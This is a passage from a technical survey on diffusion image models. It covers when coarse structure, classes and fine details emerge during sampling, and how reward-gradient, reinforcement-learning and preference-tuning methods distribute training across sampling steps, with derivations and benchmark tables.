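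Coarse structure seems to come before fine detail across the latent grid, as it does in pixels. *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation* (2026) analyses the latent's spectrum and finds that noise overwhelms its high frequencies first. But coarse and fine structure may emerge closer together than they do in pixels. *Spectrum Matching* proposes that the latents best suited to diffusion have a flatter spectrum than natural images. If power falls as $1/f^2$, the ratio of noise to image has to drop 16-fold for the visible range to grow from 2 cycles to 32. If power falls as $1/f$, the ratio has to drop only fourfold, and if the spectrum is flat, all frequencies emerge together.

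### One valley becomes two

The spectral account doesn't cover object categories, such as horses or trucks. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) starts with a dataset that contains only the numbers −1 and 1. The random sampler moves like a ball rolling over a landscape while random kicks push it. At high noise, the landscape has one valley, halfway between the two numbers. As the noise falls, the bottom of this valley rises into a ridge with a new valley on each side, and the ball rolls into one of them.

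The kicks around the time of the split almost entirely determine which valley the ball enters. After an earlier kick, the ball rolls back to the middle, and after a later one, it returns to the valley it is already in. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the landscape is the same on both sides but each ball ends up on one side. In this example, the split happens when the ratio of noise to image falls to about 1.19.

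Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, work out the case of two equally large Gaussian clusters of images with $d$ numbers each. The clusters have centres $m$ and $-m$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. On the curved path, where $a_t$ is the weight of the image, the landscape along the line between the centres is

$$V(q)=\tfrac12 q^2-\frac{2|m|^2}{d}\,\log\cosh\!\big(a_t\sqrt{d}\,q\big)\;\approx\;\big(\tfrac12-a_t^2|m|^2\big)\,q^2\quad\text{near }q=0,$$

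where $q$ is the position along that line. The valley in the middle turns into a ridge once $a_t^2|m|^2$ exceeds one half. Their general condition for the split is

$$\Lambda\,a_t^2=1,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest variance of the data in any direction, which for two well-separated clusters is $|m|^2+\sigma^2$. The 1 on the right is a convention, and Biroli and colleagues note that any number of similar size would do when $\Lambda$ is large.

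On the straight path, the condition becomes approximately $(1-t)^2\Lambda=t^2$. This is the spectral formula with the variance between classes in place of $C/f^2$. In both cases, a feature emerges when its variation across the dataset outweighs the noise. Slow waves and class differences that change many pixels both vary a lot, so they emerge early.

To test the prediction, Biroli and colleagues paused runs partway, made two copies of each, and let the copies finish with independent noise. Copies split early ended in the same class about half the time, as expected by chance with two classes, while those split late nearly always agreed. This change happened close to the predicted noise level in all five image datasets. For pictures of pandas and seashores, $\Lambda$ was 3.05 at 16 by 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 by 32, which moves the change from a noise level of about 0.64 to 0.78. Resolution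 has the same effect in the spectral account.

The fork is sharp only in the limit of very many dimensions. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (Bozorgnia, 2026) shows that with a fixed number of dimensions the change is smooth, and different ways of measuring it can give different noise levels. In the example with −1 and 1, the ridge forms at a noise-to-image ratio of 1.19, but the distribution of noisy states has a second peak only below a ratio of 1.

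Bozorgnia also proves that, with a random sampler and a perfect denoiser, the chance that a run ends in a class equals the probability an ideal observer would give that class after seeing the noisy state. If the observer is 99% sure of a class, there is at least a 98% chance that it remains the most likely class for the rest of the run. So a class that can be read from the noisy state is nearly the same as one that fresh noise can no longer change. This guarantee doesn't cover a new prompt or new weights, because they change the denoiser itself.

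If early perturbations die out, a sampler should be able to skip the earliest steps. Raya and Ambrogioni started runs from plain noise at later and later points. On the datasets they tested, the FID hardly changed up to a threshold and then got sharply worse. But these models had no text prompt. A prompt for a panda rules out seashores before the first step, so in a text-to-image model, samples diverge over whatever the prompt leaves open.

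### Critical windows

Categories in real datasets are nested. Images may divide into vehicles and animals, and the animals into cats and dogs. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) uses its title term for the narrow intervals of sampling in which particular features emerge. It proves bounds on these intervals for data made of several single-peaked clusters. The bounds depend on how far apart the groups of clusters are and how spread out each group is. Broad groups that are far apart separate at high noise, and similar subgroups separate later, at lower noise. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves such bounds without assuming anything about the shape of the data.

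In a small image model, broad categories settled before the narrower ones nested within them. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, generated 320 images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, paused each at 12 noise levels, and restarted it 12 times from every pause. A question counted as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts gave the same answer as the original image, both at that level and at all lower ones. "Vehicle or animal" settled at about twice the noise level of "which animal", and this ratio ranged from 1.75 to 2.5 depending on how strictly "settled" was defined.

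Khilar also notes that the valley does not split evenly when one class is more common. The single peak in the distribution of noisy states moves towards that class, and the rarer class gets its own peak only later. This may partly explain why prompts for female football players and male cashiers had to enter earlier than prompts for the more common pairings.

No straight line through pixel space separated the CIFAR-10 classes well enough to show two peaks, so the direction of largest variance cannot be the whole explanation. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a more general condition, in which the split comes when the average evidence for an image's class is about as large as the random variation in that evidence between samples.

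Two further studies suggest that such a split involves the whole image. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment that added noise to 344 images and regenerated each 128 times. Around the point where the class changed, changes in distant parts of the picture were correlated. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026), the area a denoiser needs as input to clean up one patch grows to nearly the whole image at almost the same time as the classes separate. Denoising is therefore more local after the main windows have closed, though a local change can still alter what the picture shows.

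### Does the order have to be this way?

The spectral derivation relies only on the facts that image power falls as frequency rises and noise power is the same at every frequency. A developer can change the noise. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) gave it the same spectrum as the images in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*. At each step, the signal-to-noise ratio is then the same at every frequency, so a model trained this way generates coarse structure and fine detail together.

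They compared the equalised process with the standard one in two pairs. Within each pair, the average signal-to-noise ratio was the same at every step. These are the FID scores for 1,000 steps, where lower is better:

| Images | Pair 1: standard | Pair 1: equalised | Pair 2: standard | Pair 2: equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA faces, 64 by 64 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
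| LSUN churches, 128 by 128 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues describe the two processes as on par, which is fair for the best scores on CIFAR-10 and churches, but the standard process did clearly better on faces. With only 50 steps, the equalised process was much better on churches in both pairs. The equalised process also produced more realistic fine detail. A simple classifier that saw only high-frequency statistics could tell the standard model's images from real ones 62% to 65% of the time, and the equalised model's about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

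So a model can make good small images without going from coarse to fine. Generating high frequencies, or fine detail, first may be harder. Falck and colleagues tried this and it failed in numerous experiments, though they could not prove that a model cannot learn it. Their image datasets went no higher than 128 by 128 pixels, and none of their models took a text prompt.

Sound shows that the order depends on the data even when the noise stays the same. In Dieleman's recordings of speech and music, power peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz instead of falling steadily as frequency rises. White noise still hides the weakest frequencies first, but in sound those are not simply the highest ones.

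Several later methods treat the noise spectrum as a design choice. *Learning What Matters* (2025) reshapes the training noise by frequency, and *Variational Trajectory Optimization of Anisotropic Diffusion Schedules* (2026) learns separate schedules for low and high frequencies. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) instead describes the coarse-to-fine order as inherent to diffusion models and adapts the sampler to it without retraining. Treating the order as inherent is reasonable for a model already trained with white noise, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

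Equalising the frequencies would not necessarily remove the forks, because two classes can still separate at a higher noise level than their subclasses if the classes lie further apart than the subclasses relative to the new noise. Falck and colleagues measured image quality and spectra but not when the class settled, so their experiment doesn't show whether the forks remain.

### Small details that carry meaning

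Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, give good evidence that low frequency is not the same as meaning. They added noise to ImageNet photographs and then denoised them. At about half of the full noising time, the class of the result changed abruptly, but parts of the original survived. A leopard became a wolf with much the same eyes, nose and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

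To measure this, they compared how an image classifier's layers responded to 10,000 photographs and to the regenerated versions. The responses in the final layer stopped matching abruptly around the class change. The match in the early layers, which respond to small local features, changed smoothly, and beyond the class change it was closer than in any other layers. This contradicts Ho and colleagues' remark that only large-scale features survive heavy noise.

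Sclocchi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a class consists of parts and each part of smaller parts, many of which can belong to several classes. The class can therefore change while some of the parts stay. The result shows that an image's meaning can change while recognisable parts of it remain. It doesn't refute the spectral formula, because an eye or a spot need not be a high-frequency feature.

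The reverse problem matters more for late-step tuning, because a small detail can decide what a picture shows after its coarse shapes have settled. The formula gives a rough idea of when such details emerge. A band that takes up a share $w$ of the image's width has a frequency of about $1/(2w)$. With $\sqrt{C}=16$ and plausible sizes for a street scene:

| Content | Coarse shape: share of width | Emerges at $t$ | Detail that decides the meaning: share of width | Emerges at $t$ |
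|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering on a shop sign | The board, 20% | 0.86 | Strokes of the letters, 0.5% | 0.14 |
| Small badge | The patch, 4% | 0.56 | Bars of the symbol, 0.8% | 0.20 |
| Weapon in a hand | A dark object, 5% | 0.62 | Parts that tell a pistol from a phone, 1% | 0.24 |
| Facial identity | The face, 10% | 0.76 | Differences between two similar people, 0.5% | 0.14 |

By these numbers, a late step could still turn a harmless badge into a hateful symbol, or one person's face into another's, without moving anything in the image. But these numbers are calculated from assumed sizes rather than measured, and they probably overestimate how late the content is decided, because the formula considers one frequency at a time while a denoiser can combine weak evidence from many pixels and frequencies.

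Two finished pictures that differ by 1 in each of 100 numbers, and are otherwise identical, lie $\sqrt{100}=10$ apart. Their noisy versions therefore form two separate peaks once the noise-to-image ratio falls below 5, at $t=0.83$. At that point, an ideal observer could tell them apart 84% of the time. This estimate errs in the other direction, because it assumes that only two pictures are possible. A real badge can also vary in position, angle, colour and lighting, all of which must be worked out from the noisy state too.

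Context can also settle a detail before it is visible, since a police uniform makes a badge likely. In measurements, accessories usually stop responding to a new prompt around the middle of the run, which suggests that small objects are often settled before their finest lines appear. But accessories are an imperfect guide to the four cases in the table, because whether someone wears glasses is a coarser detail than which letters are on a sign.

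In one test, Falck and colleagues trained models on black images with about 50 randomly placed white pixels, so fine detail was the entire content. The model with equalised frequencies drew the right number of white pixels, while the standard model drew too many.

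## Why do reward gradients often reach only the last sampling steps?

Reward gradients usually reach only the last sampling steps because backpropagating them further takes a lot of computing resources and makes them unstable. Some methods avoid backpropagating through many steps by scoring a one-step prediction of the final image made early in sampling, but reward models judge these blurry predictions poorly. Training only the late steps therefore became common because of engineering limits, not because researchers wanted to preserve the layout. Later methods reach the early steps, but most of them drop or shrink part of the gradient to do so.

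### Sample, score, backpropagate

In each round of direct-gradient tuning, the diffusion model generates an image from a prompt, and a frozen reward model scores it. Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each trainable weight would change the score, and an optimizer moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises it.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the score, through the reward model to the pixels, through the decoder to the latent $x_0$, and then through the sampling steps, starting with the last. Each of these operations must be differentiable, which excludes GenEval's pass-or-fail rules. An object detector's confidence score is differentiable, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used one to train Stable Diffusion to leave books out of its pictures.

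All steps share the same weights, so the gradient is a sum with one term per step. Count the steps from the end, so that step 1 produces $x_0$, and let $\Delta_i$ be the drop in noise level at step $i$. For a flow-matching model with a deterministic sampler,

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}=-\sum_{i}\Delta_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,J_1J_2\cdots J_{i-1}\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},\qquad J_m=I-\Delta_m\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_m)}{\partial x_m}.$$

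The Jacobian matrix $J_m$ describes how a small change in the noisy state before step $m$ affects the state after it. With 50 steps, the term for the first step contains 49 of these matrices and the term for the last step contains none.

Truncated backpropagation keeps only the gradient terms for the last $K$ sampling steps. In code, this is done with a stop-gradient, $\text{sg}(\cdot)$, which passes a value on unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that several tuning methods are the same algorithm with the stop-gradient in different places.

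### Memory

The backward pass needs the network's activations from each step it covers, and a plain implementation has to store them all. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one image at a time takes about 20 GB of memory for one sampling step, and so about 1 TB for 50 steps. Training a LoRA with 800,000 parameters instead of the model's 800 million weights reduced the total to about 500 GB.

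Gradient checkpointing cut memory use to 15 GB, which fits on one graphics card. It stores a few of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Clark and colleagues, for instance, stored only the noisy state at the start of each step and reran the network from there.

So even in 2023, memory alone did not force anyone to limit the gradient to the last step. Memory is a tighter limit for newer models. FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, 15 times as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) describes storing every step's activations as prohibitive for modern networks. Checkpointing also doesn't save computing time, because each extra step in the gradient needs another backward pass through the network.

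### Exploding gradients

The product of Jacobians is harder to deal with. If each one stretches a direction by 10%, the gradient grows 107-fold going back through 49 steps. If each one shrinks it by 10%, only 0.6% of the gradient is left. The terms for the early steps can therefore become much larger than those for the late steps, or negligible.

Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that the length of the gradient exploded as they backpropagated through more sampling steps. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that it also grew in Stable Diffusion 1.5, rapidly from about 15 steps.

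Clark and colleagues then tested how much this hurts training. They tuned the model to HPSv2 for 10,000 updates, using 50 sampling steps and passing the gradient through a different number of them in each run:

| Steps the gradient passed through | HPSv2 score on test prompts |
|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0.270 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
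| All 50 | 0.303 |

Backpropagating through the whole sampling run raised the HPSv2 score less than half as much as using the last step alone, although each update took far more computation. The full gradient is the correct one for the stated objective, so the smaller gain is a failure of optimisation and doesn't show that the early steps have little to contribute. HPSv2 was also the training reward, so the table compares how well each version raised that score, not how good the images were.

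The gradient also changed direction. When it was computed through more than 30 steps, it was nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last step alone. The multi-step gradient still includes the last step's term, so the other terms combined must be much larger. If their sum were perpendicular to the last step's term, an angle of 85 degrees would mean the sum was about 11 times as long. An update that follows the multi-step gradient therefore does almost nothing to improve the last step.

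Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length but keeps its direction, helps a little. With all 50 steps, a very low limit improved training substantially and a high one hindered it, while with one step the limit made almost no difference. But clipping did not close the gap, perhaps because it can't correct the gradient's direction when the early terms dominate it. All the runs also used the same training settings, and the long ones might have done better with different settings.

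### Methods that stop near the end

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first of these methods, ReFL (reward feedback learning), along with the ImageReward reward model. In a run of 40 steps, ReFL picks a random step between 30 and 40. It samples up to that step without tracking gradients, then runs the network once with gradients on, predicts the final image in one step and scores that prediction. Only the chosen step contributes to the gradient. Xu and colleagues also kept training on the original denoising task to slow overfitting.

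They chose this range after scoring one-step predictions throughout the run, for one prompt with several starting noises. Up to step 15, all the scores were low. Between steps 15 and 30, some of the better images began to stand out, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad ones. The reward model's poor scoring of early predictions would be a reason to use only late steps even if gradients never exploded.

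DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), the method of Clark and colleagues, runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished image. Its truncated version, DRaFT-K, passes the gradient through only the last $K$ steps. Xu and colleagues report that training only the last step was very unstable and gave bad results, whereas Clark and colleagues found that it gave the best reward for a given amount of compute. Clark's team trained a LoRA and clipped their gradients, which may have helped, but neither team isolated the cause of the difference.

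DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") repeats the last step to get more reward gradients from each image. After generating an image, it adds a little noise, as much as there is before the last step, and removes it with one pass of the network. It does this twice with different noise and adds up the reward gradients. This made training about twice as efficient as using the last step once, with around 10% more computing. Researchers have since used similar methods on larger models. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) finished training Apple's 6-billion-parameter image model with a method similar to DRaFT, using HPSv2 as the reward.

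AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, draws a new $K$ between 0 and 50 for each update and passes the gradient through the last $K$ steps. The tenth step from the end therefore contributes to about 80% of updates and the fortieth to about 20%, so the method reaches the early steps but trains the late ones far more often.

Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced the random cut-off because training with the full gradient made the model collapse within two epochs, generating the same image for every prompt. They attribute the collapse to over-optimising the reward, while Clark and colleagues attribute the poor results of their long runs to exploding gradients. The two explanations are compatible, since the oversized updates from exploding gradients could also drive a model to a single high-scoring image.

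Their results for different cut-offs show the opposite trend from DRaFT's. HPSv2, reported on a scale ten times larger, rose from 2.74 to 2.91 with the last step alone, 3.14 with the last ten, and 3.30 with a random cut-off. One possible explanation is that training with shorter gradients was slower and had not caught up by the end of these 100-epoch runs.

Wu and colleagues trained each method for two hours on four graphics cards. The methods that pass gradients through only a few sampling steps again scored highest. On HPSv2.1, multiplied by 100, ReFL reached 39.4 and DRaFT-LV 39.0, compared with 37.6 for DRaFT with ten steps and 34.0 for AlignProp.

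### Cutting the links between steps

DRTune (deep reward tuning), also by Wu and colleagues, reaches the early steps by removing the source of the explosion. It puts a stop-gradient on the noisy state as the state enters the network:

$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(\text{sg}(x_t),t,c).$$

The image is unchanged, but in the backward pass every $J_m$ becomes the identity matrix, or a number set by the noise schedule in older diffusion models. The gradient now passes only through the direct carryover of each state into the next, and never through the network's response to its input.

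Each step's gradient term then no longer depends on the others, so the method can skip most of them. It trains about a tenth of the steps (5 of 50), evenly spaced from a random starting point. It also uses ReFL's technique of stopping at a random late step and scoring the final image predicted from there in one step.

DRTune scored highest in the two-hour comparison, at 40.6. The same stop-gradient let AlignProp reach a similar reward in roughly half as many updates. Training through all the steps, which had failed in this setting, also began to work. These results suggest that DRaFT's long runs failed because of the gradients, not because training early steps is useless.

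The drawback is that DRTune ignores how later steps react to an earlier change. Suppose an update makes an early step shift the whole scene slightly to the left. The later steps might keep, cancel or exaggerate the shift, but DRTune's gradient is the same in all three cases.

### The two-step gradient

LeapAlign, a method for flow-matching models by Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, keeps some of this information. The program generates an image as usual, then picks two noise levels $k>j$ at random from the whole run. It replaces the path between them, and from $j$ to the finished image, with two leaps:

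$$\hat{x}_{j|k}=x_k-(k-j)\,v_\theta(x_k),\qquad \hat{x}_{0|j}=x_j-j\,v_\theta(x_j).$$

A leap lands near the real state but not exactly on it. LeapAlign corrects this by adding the missing difference as a constant:

$$x_j=\hat{x}_{j|k}+\text{sg}(x_j-\hat{x}_{j|k}),\qquad x_0=\hat{x}_{0|j}+\text{sg}(x_0-\hat{x}_{0|j}).$$

The states now have their true values, while the gradient sees only two passes of the network, however long the run was. The gradient follows in two lines. Write $G_k$ and $G_j$ for the derivatives of the velocity with respect to the weights at the two states, and $H_j$ for its derivative with respect to the noisy state at $j$. The state at $j$ depends on the weights through the first leap:

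$$\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial\theta}=-(k-j)\,G_k.$$

The finished image depends on them through the second leap, both directly and because $x_j$ has moved:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=-j\,G_j+(I-j\,H_j)\,\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial\theta}.$$

Putting the first line into the second gives

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=\underbrace{-j\,G_j-(k-j)\,G_k}_{\text{single-step terms}}+\underbrace{j(k-j)\,H_j\,G_k}_{\text{nested term}}.$$

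With $k=0.8$ and $j=0.4$, both single-step terms have a coefficient of 0.4, and the nested term has $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Applied to these two leaps, with $j$ as the one step that ReFL trains, the methods treat the terms as follows:

| Term | Coefficient | ReFL | DRTune | LeapAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step term at $j$ | 0.4 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Single-step term at $k$ | 0.4 | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
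| Nested term | 0.16 | Drops | Drops | Shrinks to 0.048 |

LeapAlign multiplies the nested term by $\alpha$, usually 0.3. To do this, it feeds the network $\alpha x_j+(1-\alpha)\,\text{sg}(x_j)$, which equals $x_j$ but passes back only a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient.

The size of the nested term depends on both its coefficient and $H_j$, the network's response to its input, so a small coefficient doesn't guarantee that the term is small enough to keep whole. Two simple cases with a perfect velocity estimate show how much $H_j$ matters.

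If only one clean image $x_0$ is still possible, the velocity is $(x_j-x_0)/j$. Its derivative with respect to $x_j$ is 2.5 at $j=0.4$, so the nested term is $0.16\times2.5=0.4$ and cancels the single-step term at $k$. The terms should cancel, because the second step lands on $x_0$ wherever it starts.

Now take the dataset that contains only the numbers −1 and 1, with the noisy state exactly halfway between them. A small push at this point makes one outcome more likely, and the prediction moves by $(1-j)/j^2=3.75$ times the push. The derivative of the velocity is then $(1-3.75)/0.4\approx-6.9$, and the nested term is −1.1. These are the total effects of the weights at $k$, as multiples of $G_k$:

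| State at $j=0.4$ | Nested term dropped | Nested term at 0.3 | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one image still possible | −0.40 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Halfway between −1 and 1 | −0.40 | −0.73 | −1.50 |

So the nested term distinguishes early changes that later steps will undo from those they will magnify. These cases also suggest that some of the gradient explosion comes from real sensitivity near a fork in the sampling path, not just numerical error.

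Liang and colleagues found that the full nested term made the gradient much larger and gave worse results than leaving the term out. Scaling the term by 0.3 worked best, but it only raised the HPSv2.1 score on FLUX.1-dev from 0.4064 without the term to 0.4092. Their reproduction of DRTune scored 0.3882, so most of LeapAlign's lead over it comes from other parts of the design.

Reaching early steps does not by itself raise this kind of score much. In the same comparison, the untuned model scored 0.3078, while ReFL scored 0.3852 and DRaFT-LV 0.3859, both only slightly below DRTune. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ReFL scored 0.3833 and DRTune 0.3828. Average preference scores may not capture what early-step training changes, and its effect on layout needs separate tests.

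The added constant corrects the value of the state but not its gradient, which is still the gradient of a leap that the sampler never made. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* reports that this gradient becomes unreliable and training becomes unstable when a single leap covers a long interval and misses its target by too much. LeapAlign gives such cases less weight by dividing the loss by the sum of the two misses, with a floor of 0.1 for each. The weight therefore falls from 5 when both misses are 0.1 to 1 when both are 0.5.

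### Scoring an image that is still mostly noise

ReFL's approach could be applied to early steps by stopping sampling early, predicting the final image in one step and scoring that prediction. The gradient would pass through the network only once, so it could not explode. However, the reward model would have to score a blurry prediction rather than a finished image.

An early one-step prediction is an average of the possible final images, so a dog that could still end up on the left or the right appears faintly on both sides. The sampler will never produce that picture as a finished image, and the picture's score is not the average of the two real outcomes' scores. Reward models are also trained on finished images, so blurry previews are unlike their training data. ImageReward's accuracy was close to chance on previews from step 8 of 40.

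These faults carry over to the gradient. Sharpening a blurry preview can raise its score, so the gradient pushes the network to predict one specific answer when an average is still the correct prediction. This does not necessarily improve the finished picture.

Direct-Align, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, avoids the blur by starting from a finished image. The program mixes in noise $\epsilon$ that it has drawn itself, up to noise level $t$. Since it knows $\epsilon$, it can recover the image exactly:

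$$x_0=\frac{x_t-t\,\epsilon}{1-t}.$$

This formula doesn't involve the network, so there is nothing in it to train. Direct-Align therefore lets the network remove a small part $\Delta$ of the noise and uses the known noise for the rest:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\Delta\,\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t)-(t-\Delta)\,\epsilon}{1-t},\qquad \hat{x}_0-x_0=-\frac{\Delta\,(\hat{\epsilon}_\theta-\epsilon)}{1-t}.$$

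The error of an ordinary one-step prediction has the same formula with $t$ in place of $\Delta$, so at $t=0.95$ and $\Delta=0.025$, Direct-Align's error is 38 times smaller. Shen and colleagues could recover the coarse structure of an image from states in the first 5% of the sampling run, and at 25% the result was nearly indistinguishable from the original. The reward model is therefore given a nearly finished image even when the gradient trains a very early step.

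Direct-Align needs only a finished image to start from, so it works with photographs as well as the model's own output. Shen and colleagues train at several noise levels for each image and give less weight to the late ones, where they found most of the reward hacking. Direct-Align also omits the nested term because it treats the rest of the noise removal as fixed, so its gradient doesn't account for how later steps would respond to a change in the current one.

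LeapAlign also scores the real finished image, because it adds a constant after the second leap. Liang and colleagues got worse results when they scored the one-step prediction from $j$ instead.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) makes a similar change to an existing method for flow-matching models. It takes the reward's gradient at the finished image instead of at a one-step prediction, without going back through the full chain of Jacobians. It also changes the weight on each step from $(1-t)^2$ to $(1-t)/2$, which raises the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 at $t=0.9$ and lowers it from 0.64 to 0.40 at $t=0.2$. A method can include early steps in its gradient but barely train them if their weights are small.

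### Where each method's gradient goes

The table shows what each method does in a single update. The second column lists the steps that the gradients come from, not the steps where the tuned weights act.

| Method | Steps trained | Nested terms kept? | Image scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One random step from the last quarter of the run | No | One-step prediction |
| DRaFT-K | Last $K$ | Yes, among those steps | Finished image |
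| DRaFT-LV | Last one, repeated with new noise | No | Finished image and lightly re-noised copies |
| AlignProp | Last $K$, with $K$ random from 0 to 50 | Yes, among those steps | Finished image |
| DRTune | About a tenth of the steps, evenly spaced | No | One-step prediction from a random late step |
| Direct-Align | Several noise levels, including early ones | No | Finished image, recovered with known noise |
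| LeapAlign | Two random steps from anywhere in the run | Yes, scaled down to 0.1–0.3 | Finished image |

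## Which steps do reinforcement learning and preference pairs train?

Reinforcement learning usually trains all the sampling steps or a random selection of them, and preference-pair methods usually pick noise levels at random from the whole range. Unlike truncated backpropagation, neither is inherently limited to late steps. Some steps still influence the weights more than others, because each update depends on how much noise the sampler adds at that step and how clearly that noise affects the reward. Researchers disagree about which steps to train, partly because they measure different things.

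### Learning from random moves

Policy-gradient tuning needs a random sampler. At each step, the network computes an average next state $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds fresh noise to it:

$$x_{t-\Delta}=\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\epsilon_t.$$

Because the noise is Gaussian, the program can compute how likely the network was to make this move. For a single step, the direction that makes the move more likely is

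$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c)=\frac{\epsilon_t}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

When an image scores well, reinforcement learning shifts the network's average next state towards the one the noise produced. For example, if the noise moved a cat to the left and the image scored well, the network learns to move the cat left without the noise.

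Black, Janner and colleagues applied this idea to Stable Diffusion in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). Liao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *CoCA*, write the gradient of such methods as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

Because the program treats the recorded states as fixed data, each term in the sum needs only one pass of the network, and there is no product of Jacobians that could explode. But each image provides only one number, so the method needs many images to separate the helpful random nudges from the irrelevant ones.

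According to Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, DDPO and similar early methods became unstable when researchers scaled them beyond small sets of fewer than about 100 prompts. *Flow-GRPO* and *DanceGRPO* both appeared in May 2025 and replaced the raw reward with a comparison between images. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from language-model training. The model makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and each image's advantage is

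$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four images score 20, 21, 21 and 22, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the moves that produced the last image more likely and those that produced the first less likely. The middle two images add nothing to the gradient. Both methods also limit how much one batch can change the model. Once the new weights make a rewarded move much more likely than the old weights did, that move stops contributing to the gradient.

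Liu and colleagues found that sampling with 10 steps instead of 40 during training made *Flow-GRPO* train more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. If both schedules are evenly spaced before the shift, three quarters of the noise levels in a 40-step run never occur in training, so the gains must carry over at least to neighbouring noise levels.

*Flow-GRPO* also penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. The GenEval score reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. *DanceGRPO* omits the penalty because Xue and colleagues saw little difference with it. It starts all images for a prompt from the same noise, so differences in reward within a group come only from the sampling steps. It trains a random 60% of those steps for each image.

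### One reward for every step

Each image gets a single advantage value, and both methods apply it to every step they train. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this value is the same for any step $t$. In their survey of GRPO for generation models, Liu and colleagues describe the result as a severe credit assignment problem, because the final score doesn't show which steps were responsible for it.

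Steps can learn different amounts even when they all receive the same reward. Suppose the reward only counts cats and the last step only sharpens their fur. The noise at that step is then unrelated to the reward, so the weight updates it produces cancel out over many images. In a finite batch they cancel only partly, and the remainder changes the weights at random. Giving every step the same reward therefore makes training noisier, but it doesn't systematically reinforce steps that have no effect on the reward.

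*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that crediting the reward to the final step alone gives too little feedback for stable training. In direct-gradient tuning, by contrast, Clark and colleagues got some of their best scores from the last step alone. A reward gradient shows which way to change every pixel, even if the sampler adds no noise. Reinforcement learning can only compare outcomes that differ, and the noise added at the last step changes the reward very little.

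### Why late steps can weigh more

He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each step's gradient enters the update. *Flow-GRPO* sets $\sigma_k=a\sqrt{k/(1-k)}$, where $k$ is the noise level and $a$ controls the amount of randomness. Putting this into the gradient gives

$$\Big(\frac1a+\frac a2\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\Delta k\,(1-k)}{k}}\;\cdot\;\epsilon\,A\;\cdot\;\nabla_\theta v_\theta(x_k,k).$$

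He and colleagues call the square root the scale term. It is large when the sampler adds little noise, because a small random move away from the average is then strong evidence about where the average should be. For steps of $\Delta k=0.1$ and $a=1$:

| Noise level $k$ | Scale term | Size of the added noise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early) | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
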